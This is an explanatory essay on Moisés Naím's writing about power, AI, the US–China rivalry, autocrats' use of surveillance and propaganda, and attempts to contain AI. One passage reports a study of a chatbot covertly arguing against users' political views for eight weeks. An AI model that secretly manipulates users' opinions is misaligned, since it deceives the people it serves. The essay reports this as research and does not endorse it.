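# Moisés Naím on artificial intelligence, the US–China rivalry and geopolitics

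## Who is Moisés Naím, and how does he think about power?

Moisés Naím (born 1952) is a Venezuelan writer on international politics, known mainly for two books about how people win and lose power. He earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s with a thesis on the regulation of multinational corporations, then taught at IESA, a business school in Caracas, and became its dean. He served as minister of trade and industry under President Carlos Andrés Pérez from 1989 to 1990. He has also been a director of Venezuela's central bank and an executive director of the World Bank. From 1996 to 2010 he edited *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine which changed in those years from an academic quarterly to a glossy bimonthly. He is now a distinguished fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Since 2012 he has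 presented *Efecto Naím*, a weekly programme on world affairs that the channel NTN24 broadcasts across the Americas.

For years he was also chief international columnist of the Spanish daily *El País*, and *La Repubblica* in Italy and large newspapers in Latin America carried the same column. That arrangement seems to have ended around the start of 2025. In *Columnas*, the list of Spanish-language columns on his website, nearly all the older entries are labeled *El País*, while the three newest have no label. He no longer seems to have one main outlet for a column. His author page at Project Syndicate has two commentaries, from November 2024 and February 2025. His page at The New World, a British weekly, has pieces on Trump, Musk and Putin, and his page at Linkiesta, an Italian news site, has pieces up to July 2026.

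### The End of Power

In the preface to *The End of Power* (2013), Naím recalls that as a minister in his thirties, running a large department, he could get little done and had far less power than people assumed. The book generalises from that experience. He defines power as the ability to direct or prevent what other people do, now or in the future, and argues that it has become easier to get, harder to use and easier to lose.

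The mechanism comes from industrial economics, which Naím used to teach. Economists explain the dominance of a few firms in a market partly by barriers to entry, the costs that keep newcomers out. Naím applies the idea to armies, churches, parties and states. In his account, the largest stayed dominant because challengers could not match their size, money or weapons, until three changes lowered the barriers. First, there are more people, with more goods and more schooling, and they are harder to regiment, which overwhelms the barriers. Second, people, money and ideas move across borders more, which lets them get around the barriers and escape the control of whoever used to govern them. Third, people's mentality has changed so that they accept less on authority and expect more, which wears away the deference that supported the barriers.

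One of the book's better examples comes from war. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that in wars between very unequal sides, the weaker side achieved its aims 12% of the time in wars that began between 1800 and 1849, and 55% of the time in those that began between 1950 and 1998. Naím has since added other cases. In one column, he pointed out that 2024 was the first year in which the governing party's share of the vote fell in every election held in a developed country. This fits his claim that power has become easier to lose, although a few years of high prices might have produced the same result. It doesn't show whether the winners then find power harder to use.

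Belpoliti (2014), in *La fine del potere*, a review of the Italian edition, observed that in the world Naím describes, economic interests no longer dictate to politics, as they did in Marx's chain of command. Nobody quite knows who is in charge any more. The thesis has an obvious weakness, which is that a government can also be constrained because a company or a foreign state has grown stronger. In that case, power has changed hands without decaying.

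Naím now grants part of this. In a May 2026 conversation with the Spanish magazine *Ethic* (Blázquez, 2026, *Democracy does not disappear overnight; it is first hollowed out from within*), he stood by his formula but conceded that the United States, China, Russia, the technology giants and the large financial conglomerates remain formidable concentrations of power. He said the superpowers are still powerful but "no longer omnipotent". This claim is much weaker than the book's title, since no state was ever omnipotent.

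### The Revenge of Power

*The Revenge of Power* (2022) partly answers the first book by explaining why so many strongmen looked secure if power was slipping away from everyone who held it. Naím argues that a new kind of ruler has learned to gather power in conditions that tend to scatter it. In *La revancha de los poderosos*, the Spanish edition, he describes the danger as having no army and coming from no country on a map. It corrodes free societies from within, whereas the Nazis and the Soviets threatened to destroy them from outside.

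He calls the methods the three Ps. Populism divides a country into a pure people and a corrupt elite, with the leader as the people's only true voice. Polarization turns opponents into enemies, so that supporters would rather forgive the leader almost anything than let the other side take power. Post-truth goes further than ordinary lying, because the leader confuses matters so thoroughly that citizens give up on telling true from false. Leaders hide all this behind a democratic façade. In one of his newer columns, Naím writes that today's autocrats want people to take them for democrats, at least at first, while they carry out what he describes as a coup in slow motion, dismantling day by day the democracy they pretend to protect.

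Naím often returns to the case of Hugo Chávez, who came to rule Naím's own country, Venezuela. Chávez won the presidency in a free election in 1998 and a referendum on a new constitution the next year. In 2004 his majority in the National Assembly enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with allies. Elections continued throughout, and an observer could not have said with confidence at any single step that democracy had just ended.

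The three Ps arguably don't distinguish autocrats from other politicians. Plenty of politicians in working democracies flatter the people, demonise the opposition and lie, but leave office when they lose an election. Chávez, unlike them, had a compliant court. The Ps help to explain how a leader wins enough support to try to gain control of the courts, but not why the attempt succeeds in one country and fails in another. This matters for AI, because a machine that produces convincing falsehoods serves post-truth directly but does much less to help anyone pack a court.

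### Does AI scatter power or gather it?

The two books allow opposite predictions about AI. Small groups can now use an AI subscription to do work that once took a large staff, such as writing propaganda or software. This lowers a barrier and helps challengers, which extends the argument of the 2013 book. But the most capable systems need money and machinery that few can afford, and the government or company that controls them gains an advantage that challengers lack.

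Much of the dispute is about hardware and who may have it. Developers train and run large AI models on specialised processors called advanced AI chips. Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods or services to certain foreign buyers. Chip scarcity and export controls favour those who already have chips. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, reduce that advantage, at least for people who can get enough computing power to run them.

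At Davos, in GZERO Media's *Latin America Faces Perfect Storm for Nasty Politics*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked Naím whether AI is necessarily a consolidating force. "It's both," Naím replied, adding that all technologies are double-edged swords, very good for some things and very bad for others. The conversation probably took place at the World Economic Forum of May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release, since the two men discuss returning inflation and Washington's approaches to Venezuela over energy.

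Naím's answer that AI will do both good and harm doesn't address who will end up with more power, since a benign technology can concentrate power and a harmful one can scatter it. A little earlier he had said that power would "continue to be concentrated in algorithms and leaders and their followers", which suggests concentration, though he added that nobody knew in which industries or places. The outlet's summary, that the locus of power will shift from geography to AI, is firmer than anything he said in the interview.

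### What he has published on AI

Naím used the image of a double-edged sword again in *This time it's different*, his *El País* column of May 2023. The column is his fullest general statement on AI, and in it he doubts that anyone can contain the technology. He repeated the image in *Democracy Dialogues*, a conversation about AI and Latin American democracy with Eric Farnsworth of the Americas Society/Council of the Americas (AS/COA), a forum on the politics and business of the Western Hemisphere. There he at least named two opposing groups that can use the technology, governments and activists.

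Most of what he has written on the subject since then concerns electricity. His article *Energy In & Out* appeared in October 2024 in *WE*, the magazine of the Italian energy company Eni, in an issue that opened with Rita Lofano's *Beyond AI* (2024). Naím is a founding member of the magazine's editorial board. He complained that the debate about AI and energy focused on how much power AI consumes and largely ignored how it might help produce more. He placed his main hope in nuclear fusion, where researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory use machine learning to anticipate instabilities in the plasma and adjust the controls within milliseconds. He acknowledged that it was too early to know whether the gains would outweigh the extra demand.

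Seven months later his own emphasis had moved to electricity consumption. In *Electricidad e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a column for the Argentine daily La Nación, he cites figures from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, which has a stake in the subject. According to these figures, the world's data centres used about 500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and could use 1,500 by 2030. He argues that demand on that scale will force governments to use every available energy source, whatever their political preferences. As an early sign, he points to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, who said in February 2025 that oil and gas would be part of the energy mix for decades, even though his party has a strong environmental programme.

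Linkiesta has published two articles on the same themes. Judging by its title, the first is probably the Eni piece in Italian. The second, from October 2025, is about the compromises that AI forces on the choice of energy sources. *Lo que nos está pasando* (2024), a collection of 121 short pieces, covers AI among many other subjects, but it consists largely of old columns and is unlikely to add much to the 2023 column.

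| Date | Piece | Outlet | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably May 2022 | Interview with Ian Bremmer | GZERO Media | One exchange on AI and the concentration of power |
| May 2023 | *This time it's different* | *El País* | AI in general, its misuse and its spread |
| Undated | Conversation with Eric Farnsworth | AS/COA | AI and democracy in Latin America |
| October 2024 | *Energy In & Out* | *WE* | AI as a help in producing energy |
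| 27 December 2024 | *L'intelligenza artificiale potrebbe darci presto l'energia giusta* | Linkiesta | The same |
| 19 May 2025 | *Electricidad e Inteligencia Artificial* | La Nación | AI's demand for electricity and energy policy |
| 28 October 2025 | *L'intelligenza artificiale impone compromessi sulla scelta delle fonti energetiche* | Linkiesta | AI and the choice of energy sources |
| 4 May 2026 | Interview with Pablo Blázquez | *Ethic* | One answer on AI, among many on world politics |

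None of these is about the contest between the United States and China over AI. In the La Nación column, Naím comes close to discussing rivalry between states when he predicts that countries with a pragmatic energy policy will probably outdo those that cling to ideology, but he does not say which countries he means.

AI is a small part of Naím's output. Of nineteen English-language columns on one page of his website, dating from late 2022 to 2024, one is about AI and roughly half are about war, dictators or the fortunes of large states. A column on space exploration mentions AI only as one of the things that already preoccupy everybody. Two columns discuss China, one of them together with Russia, but in these Naím focuses on China's ageing population and Xi Jinping, who, according to one headline, "lost the plot".

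## What does Naím say about the contest between the United States and China?

Naím has been writing about China for more than twenty years, mostly about what could go wrong there, as in *Only a Miracle Can Save China* (2003). In a later column, *Qué consecuencias tendrá la desaceleración de la economía china*, he called the Chinese economy sick, after 35 years of growth averaging more than 10%, and warned that everyone else would feel the effects. In *It's Not About Trump, It's About Xi* (2017), he enjoyed the reversal of roles at the start of Donald Trump's first term, when the head of the largest communist party in history was defending free trade while the American president promised import taxes.

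In these columns, Naím treats great-power competition, the rivalry between the strongest states for military, economic and technological advantage, mainly as a risk of war. In *Van Estados Unidos y China rumbo a la guerra*, he presented Harvard professor Graham Allison's thesis that the United States and China are more likely to fight in the coming decades than people think. Allison uses the term "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, for the danger that a rising power will threaten an established one and the tension will end in war. By late 2023, Naím treated that debate as a product of the years when many people expected China to overtake the United States.

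### From seven leaders to one

In *Xi lost the plot* (2023), Naím explains what had changed. For about a quarter of a century, he writes, the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee ran China together, and the top leader had to negotiate with the other six. Local officials had considerable freedom, which they often used to enrich themselves, and the party tolerated huge private fortunes, including those of technology founders. Output per person rose in those years from $310 to more than $7,000. Naím admires the results but calls the system authoritarian, corrupt and blind, though he says it could learn.

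Xi Jinping then took strategic decisions into his own hands, filled the committee with loyalists and ended the limit on his time in office. Naím says that, as usually happens with dictators, nobody near Xi dared to disagree with him after that, and he began to make mistakes. His zero-Covid policy permanently damaged the economy, and he mishandled the indebted property giants. By attacking the large technology companies, Naím says, Xi "crippled the economy's potential for innovation". This fits the thesis of *The End of Power*, because Xi gathered power easily but found it hard to use.

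Naím oversimplifies some of the history when he says that the top post changed hands every five years. Jiang Zemin led the party for thirteen years and Hu Jintao for ten. Specialists have supported his main point, however. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, lists norms that the party had developed before Xi, including retirement rules, the beginnings of an orderly succession and a tacit agreement not to pursue the most senior leaders for corruption. None of these norms remains fully intact. *China in Xi's "New Era"*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, gives a similar account of a return to personal rule, but adds that the communist parties of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had also moved towards collective leadership and lost power. Xi may well see concentrating authority as the safer course.

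The political scientist Minxin Pei doubts that China changed very much under Xi. According to the Lowy Institute's review of his book *The Broken China Dream*, Pei sees only superficial differences between Xi and Deng Xiaoping, who began the market reforms. He regards both as Leninists who put the party's monopoly of power above everything else. If he is right, the norms that Naím praises were habits that any determined leader could drop, and China grew at record speed while its politics already had this flaw. It is therefore hard to use the flaw to predict how well Chinese companies will do.

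### Fewer workers, slower growth

Naím also sees weaknesses in China that act more slowly, including its shrinking population. In *Russia's population shrinks and China's ages*, a column of April 2023, he asks whether a military superpower can stay dominant while its population falls. Russia lost six million people between 1994 and 2021. China's population fell in 2022 for the first time since 1961, with half as many births as six years earlier, and its working-age population had been falling for eight years. Fewer workers pay less tax, while the state has more pensioners to support. Beijing gave up its one-child policy in 2016 and now offers parents cash and tax breaks. Naím doubts that this will help much, since subsidies have not reversed the trend in Sweden, Italy or Australia. People also need some confidence in the future before they have children, and he takes China's falling marriage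 and birth numbers as a sign that many Chinese lack it.

In his La Nación column *Tres tendencias subterráneas* (December 2024), Naím named China's fragility as one of three dangers the world was neglecting, along with depopulation and governments that operate like organised crime. His economic evidence is selective. He reports that growth fell from 9.5% between 2000 and 2010 to 2.2% in 2020 and 3% in 2022. But 2020 and 2022 were pandemic years, and he leaves out 2021 and 2023, when official growth was above 8% and above 5%. His political evidence is better. China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, counted 435 in October 2024 alone, its highest figure on record, and soon afterwards the government made teachers, officials and executives hand in their passports.

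Naím thinks China's politics and economy are less solid than they look, but he doesn't think the country is weak in every respect. In the part of the column that matters most for technology, he says that China still has an enormous home market, immense manufacturing capacity and control of minerals that the digital economy needs. He argues that an embargo on those minerals would severely disrupt the world economy, and that China could destabilise everyone else without becoming the leading power. In a later column on the Arctic, he also writes of China's growing geostrategic weight.

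In his columns on China's fragility, Naím does not advise Washington on what to do about it. He has no known column on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek or on Taiwan's chip factories.

### Energy as a test of pragmatism

Naím mostly leaves the US–China rivalry out of his writing about AI. His article in Eni's *We WorldEnergy 62* (2024) was about fusion, while Massimo Basile wrote in the same issue about the American race for AI and Rebecca Arcesati about "the Chinese way".

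The compromises in his Linkiesta article of October 2025 are presumably the ones he had described in La Nación five months earlier. There he used Trump as his example of a politician with a favourite fuel. Trump, who said in 2024 that he hated the wind, signed an order on his first day back in office to slow the growth of wind power, and in April 2025 he signed several more to strengthen coal. Elsewhere, governments that had promised to close coal plants are keeping them open longer. Naím expects resistance from politicians who staked their reputations on opposing a particular energy source, and from industries that profit from government favour. He thinks some sources will do better than others, because costs and environmental worries still favour renewables and new kinds of nuclear plant.

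The conclusion that governments need every energy source is convenient for Eni, which sells oil and gas, though that doesn't make it wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with Naím's columns on China. He predicts that pragmatic countries will outdo ideological ones. China is building coal, solar, wind and nuclear plants, while the American president has tried to slow the growth of wind power. By Naím's test, China seems likely to do better on energy, although he doesn't draw that conclusion.

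### Did Xi cripple Chinese innovation?

Naím's claim about the technology companies is the easiest to check against what has happened in AI. The American commentator Fareed Zakaria agrees that the crackdown drove entrepreneurs into exile or silence. But in *As America fumbles, China races ahead*, Zakaria (2025) wrote that China's leaders had since corrected their course, which Naím thought Xi's dictatorship could not do.

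DeepSeek began work in 2023, the year Naím published his verdict. *DeepSeek*, a brief by the consultancy Bain, describes a company with fewer than 200 employees and the backing of a Chinese investment fund. DeepSeek said it trained its model for $6 million on 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export rules. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because the $6 million covers only the final training run of the underlying model and leaves out earlier research and the price of the chips. Still, the company's size suggests that Naím's demographic argument has little force here, since an ageing country of 1.4 billion people can find 200 very good engineers.

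"Crippled" is the wrong word for an industry that can produce such a company. Naím could reply that China would be further ahead if Xi had left the technology companies alone. Nobody can rule that out, but it is a much weaker claim than the one he made.

### How far can chip controls hold China back?

For years, American export controls dealt mainly with the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could get round them by renting computing power in a data centre abroad, since only data then crossed the border. Even so, China's technical strength has rested partly on chips whose sale the United States can restrict, such as the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used.

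Distillation weakens the controls further. In distillation, a lab asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The lab gets some of the benefit of the computing power used to build the stronger model without owning the chips. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead, because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

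Better algorithms are a more general problem for the controls, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the computing power needed falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a lab with a sixth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in a year if it learns the same methods. The leader can use those methods too, and has more chips to run them on. Controls may therefore preserve an American lead for a long time without keeping any particular capability from China for more than a year or two.

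### Is it a race?

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan with a title about winning the race. Sur's *La democratización de la IA* contrasts that plan, which aimed for unchallenged technological dominance, with one China published days later. The Chinese plan described AI as an international public good and called for AI development that would support poorer countries. It was partly advertising, since a country that is behind has good reason to ask the leader to share.

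Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the American idea of a race with one finish line and one winner, like the space race, and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's support this view. If a competitor catches up a few months later and publishes its model for anyone to use, the country that got there first has gained little more than a head start. Being first would matter far more if AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI, because a lead of a few months might then grow by itself. People who disagree about the race often disagree about how likely that is.

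The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt prefer to describe the contest in terms of empire. In their essay, which Infobae summarised in *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), they argue that the United States and China control the models, chips, infrastructure and capital behind advanced AI, and so set the terms on which everyone else does science. They compare AI to the silver that sustained Habsburg Spain. But they also point out that empires usually fall because defending what they hold exhausts their money, the consent of their people or the loyalty of their elites, and seldom because an outside enemy defeats them. New technology can also weaken a leading power. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made the rest of its own battle fleet obsolete and gave Germany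 a chance to catch up.

On this view, China can be as fragile as Naím says and still produce DeepSeek's results, just as the Soviet Union matched the United States in missiles and warheads until shortly before it dissolved. Naím's argument about one-man rule may still matter for AI, but more for how China uses the technology than for whether its engineers can build it. Xi might, for example, overrate what a new military system can do in a crisis over Taiwan, and the people around him might be too frightened to correct him.

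## How does Naím expect autocrats to use AI, and what does that mean for Latin America?

In his May 2023 column, Naím predicted that dictators, terrorists, scammers and criminals would be exploiting AI "in a very short time", with dire consequences for humanity. He didn't say how they would use it, although he noted that a machine can learn a person's voice and use it to talk to an unsuspecting listener. AI had already appeared briefly in *The Revenge of Power*, published nine months before ChatGPT's release. In the introduction, Naím lists it among the trends that would-be autocrats have learned to use, along with migration, middle-class insecurity and social media.

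He was no more specific in May 2026, when Blázquez asked him where AI was leading. He answered that nobody truly knows. He called AI one of humanity's greatest technological triumphs and one of its deepest threats, and wondered whether it would amplify our irresponsibility along with our capabilities. He didn't refer to any of the evidence on his prediction from the previous three years.

An autocrat can use AI to watch citizens, find his opponents and stop them before they organise. He can also use it to try to change what citizens believe, so that fewer of them want to oppose him. Naím has said much more about changing beliefs than about surveillance, but the evidence that AI helps autocrats is stronger for surveillance.

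### Watching citizens

Naím's clearest remarks on surveillance, which don't mention AI, come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* (2024). He called the threats "horrible" and China "probably the world champion", but added that Switzerland and other well-functioning democracies use such technologies too. He hoped people would keep in mind what was happening, and that new inventions might protect them.

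AI is useful to autocrats because it saves labour. A camera can record a crowd, but without facial recognition somebody has to identify the people in it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts, and found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area.

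It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most protests also buy the most equipment. To separate the two, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but doesn't affect police budgets. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition. The study measured unrest from news reports, so it would overstate the effect if those places had also become better at suppressing news.

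The suppliers also benefited, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it, including some for commercial customers. This counts against Naím's claim that Xi Jinping crippled Chinese innovation, because in this industry government spending on repression funded innovation.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists counted 201 Chinese deals to export facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology. Political institutions in the buying countries tended to get worse around the same time. But a government that is already becoming more repressive has reason to buy surveillance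 AI, so the imports may be a result of the decline rather than its cause.

Both studies are about facial recognition, but language models now let governments monitor text in much the same way. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to search Western social media for calls to protest against the Chinese government. It seemed to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so banning the accounts didn't shut it down.

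In *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, Cevallos calls AI the newest tool for surveilling, targeting and crushing dissent, but argues that activists can learn to use it too. This is plausible for writing, translation and organising, but much less so for surveillance, because activists have no national identity database to search and no police to act on a match.

The Journal of Democracy en Español (2026) asked whether AI will let the Chinese Communist Party dominate forever. Naím's argument about one-man rule gives some reason for doubt. If nobody near Xi dares to tell him bad news, software that reads everyone's messages may not inform him either, because people who know that the state reads their messages stop writing what they think. The software can find the few who still protest without showing how many others would like to.

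### Shaping what people believe

In 2024 Naím said in EFE's *La inteligencia artificial va a cambiar completamente el mundo* that people were already using AI to create confusion and make terrible propaganda. Jackson and Woolley (2026) recall in *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* that 2024 began with predictions that AI disinformation would soon be the greatest threat to world stability. They think some fears about AI and democracy are exaggerated and others underrated, and they are more concerned about AI's possible long-term effects on political systems.

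One of the more alarming possibilities is a chatbot that secretly tries to change its users' opinions over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

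One point could still decide a close election, and a government that controlled the country's most popular chatbot might want even that small an effect. But the open conversation worked far better, and it requires an autocrat's opponents to listen. People who distrust a government are unlikely to ask its chatbot for arguments against their own views.

Influence campaigns have had mixed results. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two of them, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under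 their names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

These campaigns seem to owe most of their reach to two old methods, a research centre with real employees and a byline in a real publication. AI made the text easier to produce, but seven busy people could have written 100 articles without it. OpenAI caught these campaigns, and it may have missed better ones.

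Post-truth depends more on confusing people than on persuading them, so none of this quite tests it. Fake recordings can help a dishonest leader even if they fool nobody, because he can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this excuse on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had only read about it, but hardly any when people had seen a video. The experiments took place before anyone could make convincing video cheaply with AI, so people may now be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real video fake.

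Autocrats also win followers in ways that have little to do with argument. In *The Dictator's New Playbook*, Naím (2022) describes Hugo Chávez's weekly television programme, where he would ask a few supporters about their lives and tearfully hug a woman who was struggling to pay for her children's school supplies. Naím writes that such moments turned followers into fans. A chatbot could hold similar conversations with millions of people at once. Naím doesn't make that connection, but he comes near it in *Charlatans* (Naím and Toro, 2025), a book about swindlers. According to a review of the book in *Kirkus Reviews*, AI can feign the intimacy of a friend and so help hucksters play on people's hopes. Chávez's guests, however, had the president's own attention, which a chatbot could only seem to offer by deceiving its users.

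Propaganda also has limits when a leader tries to seize more power than the law allows. *Is Trump Executing a Self-Coup?* (Naím, 2025) cites a dataset of 46 attempts since 1945 by leaders to overthrow their own country's institutional order. A third of them took place in the last decade, and more than four in five of the attempts by elected leaders succeeded, compared with half of traditional coups. Naím blames the three Ps for making such coups more viable, but in his own examples the result depended on force. Alberto Fujimori had the army and the intelligence services behind him when he dissolved Peru's Congress in 1992. Pedro Castillo tried the same in 2022 without enough military support and went to prison, which better propaganda would probably not have prevented.

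### Scammers, criminals and terrorists

Naím's prediction about scammers came true quickly. In early 2024, scammers used AI imitations of colleagues on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into paying out about $25 million.

A broad rise in AI-assisted hacking took longer. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency found that the attacks used existing methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and said that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

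There is less evidence about terrorists' use of AI. American prosecutors said in 2025 that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. The bombing killed him and injured four others. Instructions for making explosives existed long before chatbots, so it isn't clear how much the program helped him.

Naím was right that all these groups would use AI, though this was a fairly safe prediction about any useful technology. "Dire consequences for humanity" is a much stronger claim, and the damage so far has not been nearly that severe.

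### What AI could do for Latin America

Despite his warnings about dictators, Naím told EFE that Latin America could use AI to make a great leap in education and medicine. He also thought lithium could do for the region in this century what oil did for Saudi Arabia in the last, and said Bolivia, Chile and Argentina were together the largest producers.

The three countries have about half of the world's known lithium resources, but in 2024 Australia mined more lithium than the three combined. Most lithium goes into batteries, especially for cars. AI depends far more on chips and electricity than on lithium, so an AI boom won't necessarily make lithium exporters rich.

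Naím sees bad government as the main obstacle. In an interview with Toro Nader (2024), he said that Latin America had resources and capabilities "but also terrible governments", and described its leaders as small people facing gigantic problems. When AS/COA asked how activists could make AI serve democracy, he recommended information, education and legislation. These remedies are hard to apply under bad governments, because education and legislation depend heavily on competent ones.

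Naím is not known to have commented on what AI will do to Latin American jobs, or on the region's dependence on American or Chinese suppliers. IHU (2025) warns that rich countries are bringing home work they once sent to low-wage countries, because AI can now do it, and that this could push more Latin Americans into informal work. The World Bank estimates that AI could fully automate up to 5% of the region's jobs. That share is modest, but people there who lose a formal job often can't find another.

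### Venezuela's fatherland card

Venezuela, Naím's own country, is a good test of how much a repressive government needs AI. In *Entrevista a Moisés Naím* (Cabanillas, 2023), he said that organised crime there had once tried to bribe the government from outside but was now the state. If so, his separate categories of dictators and criminals overlap, and a tool that helps one also helps the other.

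The government's best-known instrument of control is the *carnet de la patria*, or fatherland card, which Nicolás Maduro introduced around the start of 2017. Angus Berwick of Reuters investigated it in *How ZTE helps Venezuela create China-style social control* (2018). Venezuelans used the card to get subsidised food, medical care and other benefits. Its database recorded their income, property, medical history, social media accounts, party membership and whether they had voted. The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE built the database and a mobile payment system as part of a $70 million national security project. ZTE employees worked inside Cantv, the state telephone company that ran the system.

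The system required a card number for each citizen, a database and a shortage of food, but not AI. An official who wanted to punish somebody could look up the name. Hungry people also had reason to behave well even if nobody checked their records.

In Venezuela, a simple list of names had already hurt the government's opponents. After millions of people signed petitions for a vote to remove Chávez, his supporters made the names public in 2004. In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and Rodríguez compared signers with other Venezuelans and found that the signers' earnings fell by 5% after the list came out, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

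The card did not win Maduro the July 2024 presidential election either. Opposition volunteers collected and published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed their candidate, Edmundo González, with about two thirds of the vote. Naím told Toro Nader that the fraud was clear. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner anyway, and the supreme court confirmed it. According to Naím, that court had issued 45,474 rulings between 2005 and 2013 and sided with the executive in every one. Maduro then urged people to inform on protesters, which required only willing neighbours with phones and VenApp, an app for reporting problems such as power cuts.

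AI played a small part in Venezuelan propaganda. In 2023 state television showed videos in which AI-generated presenters, speaking English, claimed that the economy was doing better than people said. After the 2024 election, Venezuelan journalists created two AI presenters, *El Pana* and *La Chama*, to report on the repression without showing their own faces. The government and activists both used AI, as Naím said they could, though the government also had the power to imprison people.

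By May 2026 Naím saw "a surprising transition" under way in Venezuela, supervised by Donald Trump and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio. He told Blázquez that he welcomed the efforts to revive the oil industry but was troubled by the slow release of political prisoners. He didn't mention the card, but a democratic government would have to decide what to do with a database that records who belongs to which party and who depends on the state for food.

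## Does Naím think the spread of AI can be contained?

Containment means keeping a technology away from new holders or from harmful uses. Naím wrote in *This time it's different* in May 2023 that history shows containment doesn't work. Within a year, he praised the best-known case in which it has largely worked.

### The argument of May 2023

Naím begins the column by saying that most inventions that supposedly "change everything" change rather little, because something better soon replaces them. He makes an exception for AI, which he expects to affect nearly every occupation and which people have adopted very quickly. He cites a report by the bank UBS that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while TikTok took nine months and Instagram two and a half years. He was right that AI was not a fad, but fast adoption is poor evidence of that. Two months after the column, Meta's Threads,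 an imitation of Twitter, got 100 million sign-ups in five days but changed little about daily life.

Next he argues that every technology serves good and bad ends. Printers used Gutenberg's invention for the Bible and for *Mein Kampf*. The same is true of hammers, so the point gives no special reason for alarm about AI. He then predicts that dictators and criminals will exploit AI, and that stopping them will be hard. To show how serious the danger is, he relies on people in the AI business, such as company head Tom Siebel, who called the risks "terrifying".

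Naím writes that "efforts to contain the spread and misuse of new technologies don't work", and gives nuclear weapons as his only example. He adds that a recent proposal for a moratorium on AI shows that even leading experts feel unready. He concludes that our only alternative seems to be to adapt as quickly as we can, but he doesn't say what adapting would involve.

Even if his premise were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because a policy that only slows a technology down still gives people time to adapt. A hospital with a year's warning of a new hacking tool can repair its computers before criminals get the tool.

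### The moratorium letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the proposal as an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be publicly verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs didn't agree quickly. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others. Naím describes a moratorium on AI research and development, but the signatories expressly said they didn't want to halt AI development in general.

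No major lab announced such a pause. Musk had founded his own AI company that same month. By the following spring, Google and Anthropic had both released models that rivalled GPT-4.

Governments did start to pay attention. The letter may have helped, though ChatGPT would probably have got politicians interested anyway. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest training runs. The next month, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

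The letter supports Naím's claim that experts felt unready. It is weaker evidence that containment fails, because no government tried to enforce the pause.

### Have nuclear weapons kept spreading?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. North Korea was the last to acquire them and first tested one in October 2006. When Naím wrote that nuclear weapons "continue to spread around the world", no new country had acquired them for more than sixteen years, and none has openly done so since.

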